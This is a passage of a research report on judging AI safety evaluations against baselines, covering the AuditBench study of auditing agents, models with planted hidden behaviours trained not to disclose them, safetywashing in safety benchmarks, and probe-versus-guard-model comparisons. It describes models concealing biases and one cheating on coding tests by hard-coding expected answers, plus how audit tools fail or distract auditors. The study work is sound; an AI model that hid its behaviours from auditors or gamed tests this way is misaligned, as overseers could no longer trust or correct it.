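A test can also be worth running even if it can't change any of the developer's own decisions. Customers and regulators usually know much less than the developer, so a published result may change what they do. It also lets outsiders hold the developer to its claims later. A developer that knows it will have to publish may take more care during training, and the results give the next model something to be compared with. For these purposes, the baseline is what the public already knows. But publishing the result of a weak test can do harm, because few readers of a press release would work out how much risk remains. A model that passed the test that catches half of all flaws would still have a 5.8% chance of having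 one.

### AuditBench: what tools add to a conversation

An auditor with no special tools can still talk to the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measure how much various tools add to what an auditor can learn that way. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

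The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits unrealistically easy, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method trained the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and a harsher method also penalised disclosures. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing disclosure gave 56 models.

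An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 did the auditing. Its instructions said that the model had a planted behaviour, and it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. One set was ordinary chat, and each of the others added a single tool to chat. Here are some of the results:

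| Tool added to chat | What it does | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The model continues many raw texts, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The model writes the user's next message in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The model has to continue answers from many given openings | 51.6% |
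| Any of these three without scaffolding | The agent writes each input itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads tests that another auditing program ran | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that a helper model writes 20 or 100 inputs at a time and the agent receives all the outputs. Without this help, the same three techniques added nothing to chat, so the improvement could come from the techniques or from trying so many inputs. The 25,000-token limit doesn't settle which, because it doesn't count what the tools return. Separating the two explanations would have required a scaffolded version of ordinary chat, which wasn't among the 13 sets.

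Results also varied widely between the models behind the 58% average. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned to imitate unrevealing answers, and in 82.6% on those trained with the harsher method. Since each type makes up a quarter of the models, the average on conversation-trained models must have been only about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own hidden behaviour will reproduce some of them when asked to continue a document. Developers don't normally train a model on thousands of descriptions of its hidden flaw, so the 31% figure may be the better guide to an audit of a real model.

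Five of the tools read or alter the model's activations. On document-trained models that had only imitated unrevealing answers, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with the harsher method.

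Whether such a tool seems useful also depends on the baseline. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the output of a sparse autoencoder. With scaffolded prefilling, which doesn't require access to the activations, it succeeded in 15 of 16. An auditor who already had scaffolded prefilling could have gained at most one more success from the sparse autoencoder.

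These success rates are detection rates. AuditBench provides no false positive rate, because every one of its models has a planted behaviour. In a real audit, the model may be sound, and an agent that always submits ten suspicions would still raise an alarm. A developer needs both rates to calculate the value of an audit. It would also help to know how often an agent succeeds if it submits ten guesses without talking to the model, since flattery and self-promotion are fairly obvious guesses.

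### Evidence the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested, without an agent, whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the output would point an auditor towards it. Tools that did well in these tests didn't always help the agent, and the researchers give three reasons for this.

The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed little.

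Some tools also distracted the agent. Petri's default tests focus on dramatic scenarios such as sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri. The summaries helped the agent detect deference to users who are wrong, a behaviour that emerges over a long conversation, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the agent's success on a model with strong views about animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Honesty steering caused a different problem by often making models confess to faults they didn't have.

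Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are a good clue for someone who already knows about the cheating. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

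An audit tool's score on stored outputs is therefore not enough to show what the tool adds. Measuring that requires running the whole audit with and without the tool, using the auditor that will do the work. A stronger model than Haiku might need less scaffolding and be harder to distract, so these results could depend on the agent as well as the tool.

### How the test models are made

Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Among the first AuditBench models, those trained with the harsher method sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about 20% of audit transcripts and traced it to a bug in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments, so the results above come from the corrected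 models.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that such side effects can distort comparisons between auditing tools. They propose that researchers check whether the model shows the planted behaviour when it should and not otherwise, whether it keeps the knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from, and whether its written reasoning and activations are free of obvious traces of the training.

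They applied these checks to 80 small models from an earlier project called Pando, each trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. On a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the original model, the Pando models scored 86% for chat quality and 47% for the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead of on examples to imitate, recovered much of the loss. After this retraining, the logit lens, an auditing tool that translates a model's internal activations into words, improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. In a second set of 19 models, the tool's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

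Those two results suggest that damaged models make the logit lens look worse than it is. Results from a new set of medical models are more mixed. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. They had an AI agent audit 163 of these models three times each. A method related to the logit lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40).

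The value of the tools also varied with the bias. All three tools that read or alter activations helped the agent find the racial bias. For the age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's score by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. This may be partly because an auditor could learn more about some biases than others just by reading the model's written reasoning. The agent did better without special tools when a model mentioned its bias there more often (a correlation of 0.79), which leaves less for other tools to add.

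The study shows correlations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these don't prove that damage to a model causes tools to succeed or fail. The 163 models cover only three biases, and many differ only in their training settings, so they provide less evidence than 163 unrelated models would. The checks also measure realism by similarity to the original model. That makes sense for a small flaw added late in training, but a flaw that developed throughout training might affect much more of the model.

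The success rates in AuditBench probably would not carry over to real models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose flaws emerged naturally, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model and leaves readable traces. Even the ranking of tools changed with the training method, so a tool's AuditBench average isn't a good reason for a developer to buy it. A more direct test would be to audit old models whose flaws became known only after release, using an agent that hadn't read about those flaws. Including models that turned out to be sound would also provide the missing false positive rate.

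### Capability scores as a baseline

Every new model comes with scores for general knowledge and reasoning. If a safety benchmark ranks models in the same order as those scores, it adds little to what the deployer already knows. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score per model, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking matched the ranking by capability score.

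The table shows some of their results, all scored so that higher means safer. The last column is the square of the correlation.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral norms | +0.82 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 | 66% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups equally | +0.33 | 11% |
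| TAP | Resists automated jailbreaks | −0.43 | 18% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | 45% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | 77% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied had a high positive correlation with capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing, and they recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark.

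"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" doesn't class WMDP as prone to safetywashing, because more capable models do worse on it. But a correlation of −0.88 with capabilities makes the score just as predictable as one of +0.88 would, so for an ordinary model, WMDP gives a deployer less new information than TruthfulQA does. WMDP becomes useful when a developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because capability scores alone can't show whether this worked.

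How much a test adds can depend on how it is scored. The Brier score, a common measure of how well calibrated a model's stated confidence is, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while another measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so comparing models by their Brier scores mostly compares their accuracy.

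### Replies to the argument

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the paper in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and readers raised several objections. One commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. A correlation could then reflect the history of the industry instead of a fault in the benchmark, and researchers could lower it by choosing different models. In reply, adamk agreed that correlations depend on the choice of models and may not last. He thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques.

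Another commenter, nostalgebraist, noted that correlation doesn't show how much scores vary. Suppose ten models score between 60.0% and 60.9% on a safety benchmark, in exact order of capability. The correlation is perfect, but a gain of 0.9 points is too small to advertise as a breakthrough. A safety method that raised the score to 75% would stand out.

The post also limits its argument to benchmarks on which researchers compete for higher scores, and excludes diagnostic tests of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The exclusion matters because release decisions often depend on such thresholds. A developer may know that its new model is more capable than any earlier one and still need a test to find out whether the model can help an amateur make a weapon.

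### Later tests of the argument

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), covers 39 safety benchmarks, 17 capability benchmarks and 53 models. It confirms the concern that some safety tests reflect general capability. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

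But Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agree only weakly. They suggest that benchmark designers may mean different things by a word like "bias". A deployer therefore can't assume that an earlier bias test makes a new one redundant.

Other safety tests do repeat each other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that three factors accounted for 77% of the variation. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two well-known tests of how models respond to harmful requests, belong to the same factor. OR-Bench-Hard, which measures refusals of harmless requests, is at the opposite end of that factor. A developer that has already run HarmBench would probably learn more from a test that belongs to a different factor than from SORRY-Bench.

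Capability is a very poor substitute for some measures of behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) scores how inclined models are to act unsafely, and its safety scores correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranked near the top on LMArena but had one of the worst PropensityBench scores.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent actions are unsafe, and the headline measure is F1. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a predictor that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

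The link with capability also depended on the measure. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. That lower correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models, so small samples can be badly misleading here.

Wang and colleagues tested what a safety benchmark adds to capability scores, using AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent goes in carrying out harmful tasks. After adjusting for scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, so AgentHarm captures something about harmful behaviour that the capability scores don't. The estimate comes from 19 models, and its interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. If 0.72 is about right,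 the jailbreak test accounts for roughly half of the variation in AgentHarm ranks that capability leaves unexplained. A developer that had already run the jailbreak test would therefore learn less from AgentHarm than one that had only capability scores.

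## Why published comparisons are often weak, and how to tell

Few deployers can test every check themselves, so most rely on published comparisons. Researchers who propose a method usually also choose what to compare it with. In two fields outside AI safety, reviewers have counted how often that choice favoured the new method.

### How often papers use weak baselines

The more detailed count comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to try to solve the equations for moving fluids faster than conventional programs, called solvers.

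McGreivy and Hakim first looked through the titles of everything published since 2016 by researchers they knew in the field. They then checked every paper that cited either of two key articles. Of 358 candidates, 82 compared the speed of a machine learning method with a conventional solver's. The machine learning method was faster in 76 of these papers and slower in 4, and results were similar or mixed in the other 2.

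The reviewers checked the 76 wins against two rules. The first rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver usually divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Many papers timed a solver on a fine grid against a less accurate neural network, although a coarser grid would have made the solver faster too. The second rule is to use an efficient solver as the baseline, because a poorly chosen one can be orders of magnitude slower than the best.

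At least 41 papers broke the first rule and 25 broke the second. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 followed both, and 2 were doubtful. The papers that followed both tended to report smaller improvements. The equivalent rules for a fair test of a safety check are to set both sides to the same false positive rate and to compare the check with the strongest feasible alternative.

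McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with a better baseline. Here are four of them:

| Published result for the machine learning method | Result against a better baseline |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The better baseline beat the machine learning method in seven of the ten cases. That share may not hold for all 76 papers, because the reviewers mostly picked highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems.

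Unfavourable results also tend to go unreported. In a random sample of papers from the wider field, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, none mentioned only negative results, and 12 mentioned both.

As a further test, McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on a popular method that its users believe is slower than conventional solvers. Only 5 of them (8%) gave a speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that reported a win (80%). This gap is partly due to how the papers were selected, because all 76 had to report a speed comparison somewhere. Only 7 of the 60 papers on the slower method reported one anywhere, and 5 of those 7 put it in the abstract, a similar proportion to the 76. The better evidence of bias is that the other 53 papers didn't mention speed at all.

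The second count comes from the review of mood prediction described at the start of this report, in which about 77% of studies used the easier of two trivial predictors as a baseline. DeMasi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for studies published since 2010 with words such as "stress" or "depression" in the title, and kept those that used sensor data to predict participants' repeated self-reports. They also ran standard algorithms on two public datasets of phone locations. The algorithms seemed to work well mainly because they predicted each person's usual state.

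Neither count includes papers on AI safety, and the percentages can't simply be applied to them. Fluid solvers have a setting that trades accuracy for speed, and ignoring it was the most common mistake in that field. In mood prediction, a person's average mood is easy to guess. Comparisons involving guard models and probes can go wrong in different ways, so the share of weak ones could be higher or lower. The causes probably do apply, since most of them have little to do with fluids or moods.

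### Rewards for positive results

McGreivy and Hakim think most researchers mean well. People who work on machine learning for science are more interested in finding where it helps than in reporting where it doesn't. Journals and conferences also reward new ideas that work, and careers in the field depend on the belief that the methods are useful.

They add that papers with weak baselines are more likely to be accepted and widely cited. Their own data neither confirm nor refute the claim about citations. Of the 14 fair comparisons among the 76 papers, 8 are in the more cited half and 6 are in the less cited half, so a weak baseline doesn't seem to have made much difference to how often a paper was cited.

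Selective publication can produce false gains even if every team is honest. Suppose 100 teams each test a new check on 100 harmful requests, and every check is exactly as good as its baseline. If the standard error of the difference is 3.4 percentage points, as in the earlier example of two combined checks, about seven teams will measure a gain of more than 5 points by chance. If only those seven publish, the published gains will average 6.5 points, even though the checks add nothing. With 1,000 harmful requests per test, almost no team would measure a gain that large.

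In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) found signs of inflated accuracy in studies that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Smaller studies reported higher accuracy, although a program trained on more data should do at least as well as one trained on less. They blame publication bias and the repeated use of the same test data during development. They built a statistical model of both effects and used it to estimate the accuracy each field could really reach.

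| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later, larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75% |

The later result falls inside the interval for two of the three disorders. For autism, it is well below the interval, so the correction may have been too small. Saidi and colleagues studied accuracy rather than gains over a baseline, but selecting only good results should inflate both.

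### Effort, expertise and access

Most teams tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019), a half-joking guide to misleading readers, recommends searching systematically for the best settings for your own method and running the others on their defaults. The guide has no data on how common this is, but the gap between Google's linear probe and another group's linear method, described earlier, shows how much tuning can matter.

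Researchers may also not know the best alternative. McGreivy and Hakim blame many of the inefficient baselines on machine learning researchers' lack of experience with conventional solvers. One paper used a two-dimensional program as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem. The two say that even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest, and that specialists haven't published enough comparisons to help outsiders choose. In AI safety, a team that builds probes presumably knows other probes best, and may have little experience writing prompts for a classifier or retraining a guard model.

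Cost is a good reason for leaving out some baselines, such as retraining a very large model, but not for leaving out a prompted classifier. At the prices in BELLS-O, GPT-5.2 could classify 1,700 test requests for less than two dollars, even if all of them were jailbreaks.

Lack of access to closed models is a more serious obstacle. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared the size of their probes with that of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The developers of those models don't publish their sizes, so the researchers used an estimate of 8 billion parameters for each, based on press reports, and warned that it was very uncertain. Outside researchers also can't put a probe into a closed model, so they can't test it against a prompted classifier on the same model.

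Once a weak baseline is published, other papers may adopt it. Two of the ten fluid papers that McGreivy and Hakim re-examined used the same baseline, a particular solver on a 64-by-64 grid. Both reported speed-ups of orders of magnitude, which shrank to a factor of seven against a better solver. Reusing a baseline lets readers compare papers with each other, but it also repeats any mistake in the original choice.

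Even a good baseline soon goes out of date. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, and *Beyond Linear Probes* appeared at a conference in 2026. By then, deployers could already choose from much newer models. Researchers can hardly avoid this delay, because writing and peer review take months, but they can publish their code so others can repeat the comparison with a newer model.

### Commercial interest

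Drug companies often pay for the trials that compare their products with competitors'. *Maintenance of response with atypical antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia*, for example, pools five trials sponsored by Eli Lilly, the maker of olanzapine. Four of its five authors worked for Lilly, and the fifth was a writer from a company Lilly had hired. They found that olanzapine was better than three rival drugs at keeping patients well after they had responded to treatment, and not significantly different from a fourth.

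This doesn't prove that the comparison was biased. The trials were double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug, and the authors checked that the result held under different assumptions. Olanzapine may simply be better in this respect. But the analysis was post hoc, meaning the authors planned it after the trials had ended. A sponsor can then choose among many outcomes, and is more likely to publish one on which its drug does well. The sponsor of a new trial can also choose the rival drug and its dose. We can't tell from a single analysis how often companies use this freedom. A reader could learn more by checking whether trials funded by the other drugs' makers had the same result.

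Companies can also leave trials unpublished. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* compares the published literature with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration. It lists about two dozen trials by six sponsors, four of which never appeared in a journal (two of aripiprazole and two of ziprasidone).

Companies that sell guard models have the same freedom to decide which rivals to include, which prompt to give them and which dataset to use, and no regulator keeps a comparable record of their tests. OpenAI's comparison of its gpt-oss-safeguard models, for instance, left out guard models from other companies. The figures can still be accurate, but they apply only to the rivals, prompts and data that the company chose.

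### When a weak baseline is justified

Researchers sometimes need a weak baseline to find out why a method works. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, the new probe starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds terms that multiply activations together. Comparing it with the linear probe shows what the extra terms contribute. A comparison with GPT-4o-mini couldn't show this, because GPT-4o-mini differs from the new probe in almost every respect.

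Reproducibility is another good reason to use a small open model as a baseline. Because its weights are fixed, it will give other researchers the same results in five years, whereas a company may change or withdraw a closed model at any time. A paper that uses only open baselines may be less useful to a deployer this year but easier for other researchers to build on.

A weaker baseline can also give a new idea time to improve, as the NIH panel argued about early trials of therapies.

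These reasons justify the baseline but not every conclusion drawn from it. A comparison with a linear probe supports the claim that the extra terms improve a probe, but not that deployers should replace their guard model with the new probe. Similarly, beating an old open model shows only progress since that model. Such comparisons are a problem only when the abstract or a press release uses them to support a broader claim.

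### Questions for judging a paper

The questions below are ordered to help a deployer rule out a paper as quickly as possible. The first two take a few minutes to answer, and the later ones require reading the appendices.

1. What exactly does the paper claim to be better than? Be suspicious if the abstract says "state of the art" without naming the competition, or if the strongest rival appears only in an appendix. McGreivy and Hakim found three papers whose abstracts reported a win over a weaker baseline than the one in the main text or appendix.
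2. Is your own alternative among the baselines? It's a bad sign if every baseline belongs to the same family as the new method, such as a probe that competes only with other probes.
3. How well does something very simple do? If the paper gives no score for a trivial predictor or a simple baseline, you can't tell whether the test was hard. Minhas and colleagues give the example of a complex model with 97% accuracy whose authors don't mention that a simple one reached 95%.
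4. Did both sides get the same training data and the same amount of tuning? Look for a rival used "off the shelf" against a method trained on data from the same source as the test.
5. Did the checks have the same false positive rate and a similar cost? A single summary score such as F1 can hide large differences in both.
6. Does the advantage survive on data from another source? A paper that tests only on held-back parts of its training dataset may be measuring how well the method learned that dataset.
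7. Is the gain larger than the noise, and does it hold overall? A headline that begins with "up to" usually describes the best of many results.

A paper can do badly on the second question and still be good research, but a deployer would need to run the missing comparison before acting on the paper's results. Failing the fourth or fifth question is more serious, because it casts doubt even on the comparison the researchers did make.

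### Beyond Linear Probes

Oldfield and colleagues' probe can use up to five sets of terms. The first set is the linear probe, and each further set captures more complicated interactions between activations. A deployer can stop after the first set to save computation, or add further sets only for requests where the result is still uncertain. The researchers trained the probe to recognise harmful requests in WildGuardMix, a public dataset with many disguised attacks, using activations from four open models.

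The abstract claims, modestly and accurately, that the new probe competes with or outperforms other non-linear probes of the same size. The main baselines are all probes, which suits that claim. The researchers also tuned them properly, searching for good settings separately for each design, and gave the non-linear probes equal numbers of parameters.

The gains over the linear probe are small, though. The full probe's F1 was higher by 0.8 points on Gemma, 1.4 on gpt-oss, 1.2 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen, and on Llama a simpler non-linear probe did better still. The introduction mentions improvements of up to 10%, but these apply to particular categories of harm on certain models. Since an accuracy of 90% on about 1,700 test requests has a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points, some of the overall gains could be due to the choice of requests. (The margin on a difference between two probes would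 be somewhat smaller, because both classified the same requests.)

A deployer will be more interested in the appendix, which compares the probes on Gemma with general models and guard models.

| Check | F1 on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|
| New probe | 88.5 |
| Linear probe | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | 83.2 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.9 |
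| ShieldGemma 2B | 69.9 |

Unlike the language models, the probes had been trained on WildGuardMix's training data. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they put little work into the prompt. They call the results promising initial evidence, which is fair. Still, the choice of guard models is unfortunate. ShieldGemma was among the weakest systems in BELLS-O, although this comparison used its optimal threshold. The table also omits WildGuard, a much better guard model from the project that produced the dataset.

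The unequal training data may explain the whole gap between the probes and the guard models. A later study, discussed below, retrained a smaller version of Llama Guard on WildGuardMix and tested it on the same test set. The published precision and detection rate imply that the model's F1 rose from about 75 to 88, almost the same as the new probe's 88.5. GPT-4o-mini came within two points of the probe with no training examples, so a deployer who already pays for a general model might close that two-point gap by improving the prompt.

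Oldfield and colleagues also tried their WildGuardMix probes on other datasets. On ToxicChat, the new probe wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless requests, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and caught slightly more of the harmful ones. This is a larger and more useful improvement than the one on WildGuardMix. But both false-alarm rates are too high for a public chatbot, and only 44% of the requests the new probe flagged were labeled harmful.

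Some of these errors reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmful. For example, the probe flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat labels harmless. The researchers consider such flags reasonable, but a deployer whose policy allows these requests would still have to deal with the flags.

The paper's results are therefore a good reason for probe designers to try the extra terms. They don't show whether a deployer should choose a probe over a guard model, because in the only comparison between the two, just one was trained on relevant data.

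### D²-Monitor

*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the previous paper, makes a fairer comparison. It studies diffusion language models, which produce a whole text at once and then refine it over many steps. A linear probe gives a score at each step. If the score stays close to the dividing line between safe and harmful for many steps, the monitor passes the request to a larger probe. The researchers call staying near the line "hesitation" and show that the linear probe makes more mistakes on requests with more of it.

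According to the abstract, D²-Monitor achieves state-of-the-art performance and offers the best balance of effectiveness and cost among itself and eight baselines. All eight are probes. The main text also reports a comparison with Llama Guard 3 1B, a guard model with about a billion parameters, which the researchers retrained on the same data as their monitor. The table shows the F1 scores for monitors trained on WildGuardMix, using one of the four diffusion models. (These scores average the results for harmful and harmless requests, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.)

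| Test data | Llama Guard, as released | Llama Guard, retrained | D²-Monitor, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 78.8 | 89.9 | 89.5 and 89.3 |
| ToxicChat | 60.7 | 80.4 | 73.2 and 75.3 |
| OpenAI-Moderation | 73.6 | 74.5 | 68.9 and 70.5 |

If Liu and colleagues had used Llama Guard only as released, D²-Monitor would have appeared to win by more than 10 points on WildGuardMix. Retraining Llama Guard removed that lead. The retrained version clearly beat D²-Monitor on data from other sources, and even the released version beat it on OpenAI-Moderation. A deployer's traffic will rarely look like the training dataset, so the last two rows are probably a better guide to performance in use.

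The researchers report this result and describe the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data as an open problem for all probes. They also acknowledge the usual trade-off between a guard model, which can cover many models, and a probe, which takes less compute to run.

Some details of the comparison favour D²-Monitor. For the tests on unfamiliar data, the researchers chose its two thresholds using labelled examples from the new dataset, but Llama Guard had no such help. They report that the choice of thresholds makes little difference, so this advantage is probably small, and Llama Guard scored higher anyway. The table also shows results for one of the guarded models on which D²-Monitor does better. On the largest of the four models, it scored at most 83.5 on WildGuardMix, more than 6 points below the retrained Llama Guard, whose score doesn't depend on the guarded model.

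Other details of the comparison favour Llama Guard. F1 doesn't account for running costs, and D²-Monitor uses less than a thousandth as many parameters. The paper counts the average number used per request, which understates the memory needed because the larger probe has to stay loaded even when it isn't running, but D²-Monitor is tiny either way. The retrained Llama Guard also wrongly flagged 32.7% of the harmless texts in OpenAI-Moderation, up from 26.8% before retraining, so it couldn't be used on such traffic without adjusting the threshold.

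Both papers leave some of the questions above unanswered. They rank the checks by F1 instead of setting them to the same false positive rate, and neither lists a word counter among its baselines. A word counter would have been easy to add and informative, because word counts performed nearly as well as probes on familiar data in *False Sense of Security*.

D²-Monitor looks like a good option for a deployer that has a fixed diffusion model, has very little spare computing power, and can label some of its own traffic for training. On this evidence, the retrained guard model is a better choice for a deployer that serves many models or expects unfamiliar requests. A reader could not draw either conclusion from the comparison with eight other probes.

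### What might improve published comparisons

In an independent benchmark, the people promoting a method don't choose the baseline. BELLS-O is one example, though its organisers still had to choose the prompts and products, and its results go out of date as quickly as any others. Such benchmarks are also better suited to systems that read text than to probes. To include a probe, the organisers would have to run the model it was trained on, and two probes built for different models would be hard to compare.

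Researchers could also commit to a baseline before they see any results. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which reviewers assess the planned experiment and a journal or conference promises to publish it however it turns out. This would remove the temptation to switch to a baseline that is easier to beat, and negative results would be published. A list of planned studies would also let other people find out which ones are missing from the journals, as the regulator's list of antipsychotic trials did.

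The speed of AI development makes it harder to commit to a baseline in advance. A team that chooses a particular guard model in January may find by June that nobody uses it any more. It could commit to a rule instead, such as "the open guard model with the best score on a named benchmark on the day we run the final test". That keeps the comparison current without letting the team choose the baseline after seeing the results.

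A baseline can also be part of the measure, as in the skill scores that weather forecasters use. DeMasi and colleagues propose such a measure, called user lift, for medical predictions. For each person, it subtracts the algorithm's error from the error of always guessing that person's usual state. Researchers then report how the lift varies between people and test whether the average is above zero. A safety team could do the same for each customer by subtracting the new check's error from the error of the customer's current check. This might show that a check with a good average helps a few customers a great deal and the rest not at all.

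Funders could set challenge problems with an agreed scoring method and either a standard baseline or none. McGreivy and Hakim cite the long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins as a model. They want such problems to be valuable, unsolved or very laborious by existing methods, and easy to verify. Judgments about harmful requests are hard to verify because the correct answer depends on the deployer's policy, as in the bikini wallpaper example. A challenge would therefore have to include a written policy and labels that follow it.

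Peer review is the easiest place to start, since it already exists. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that reviewers should reject a paper that doesn't follow good practice when comparing its method with a baseline, but not one whose method loses to the baseline. They would also require a paragraph explaining how the researchers chose the baselines and why the comparison is fair. Researchers who aren't sure which baseline is strongest should say so or ask a specialist.

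A required paragraph could become a formality, and reviewers who don't know the alternatives may not notice what is missing. A short table listing each method's false positive rate, running cost, training data and tuning effort would be harder to fake. Having a language model write a simple baseline, as Ellington and colleagues did, would also make it easy for reviewers to ask for one more comparison. Reviewers would have to ask consistently, though, because a team that volunteers a strong baseline while its competitors use weak ones will make its own method look worse than theirs.
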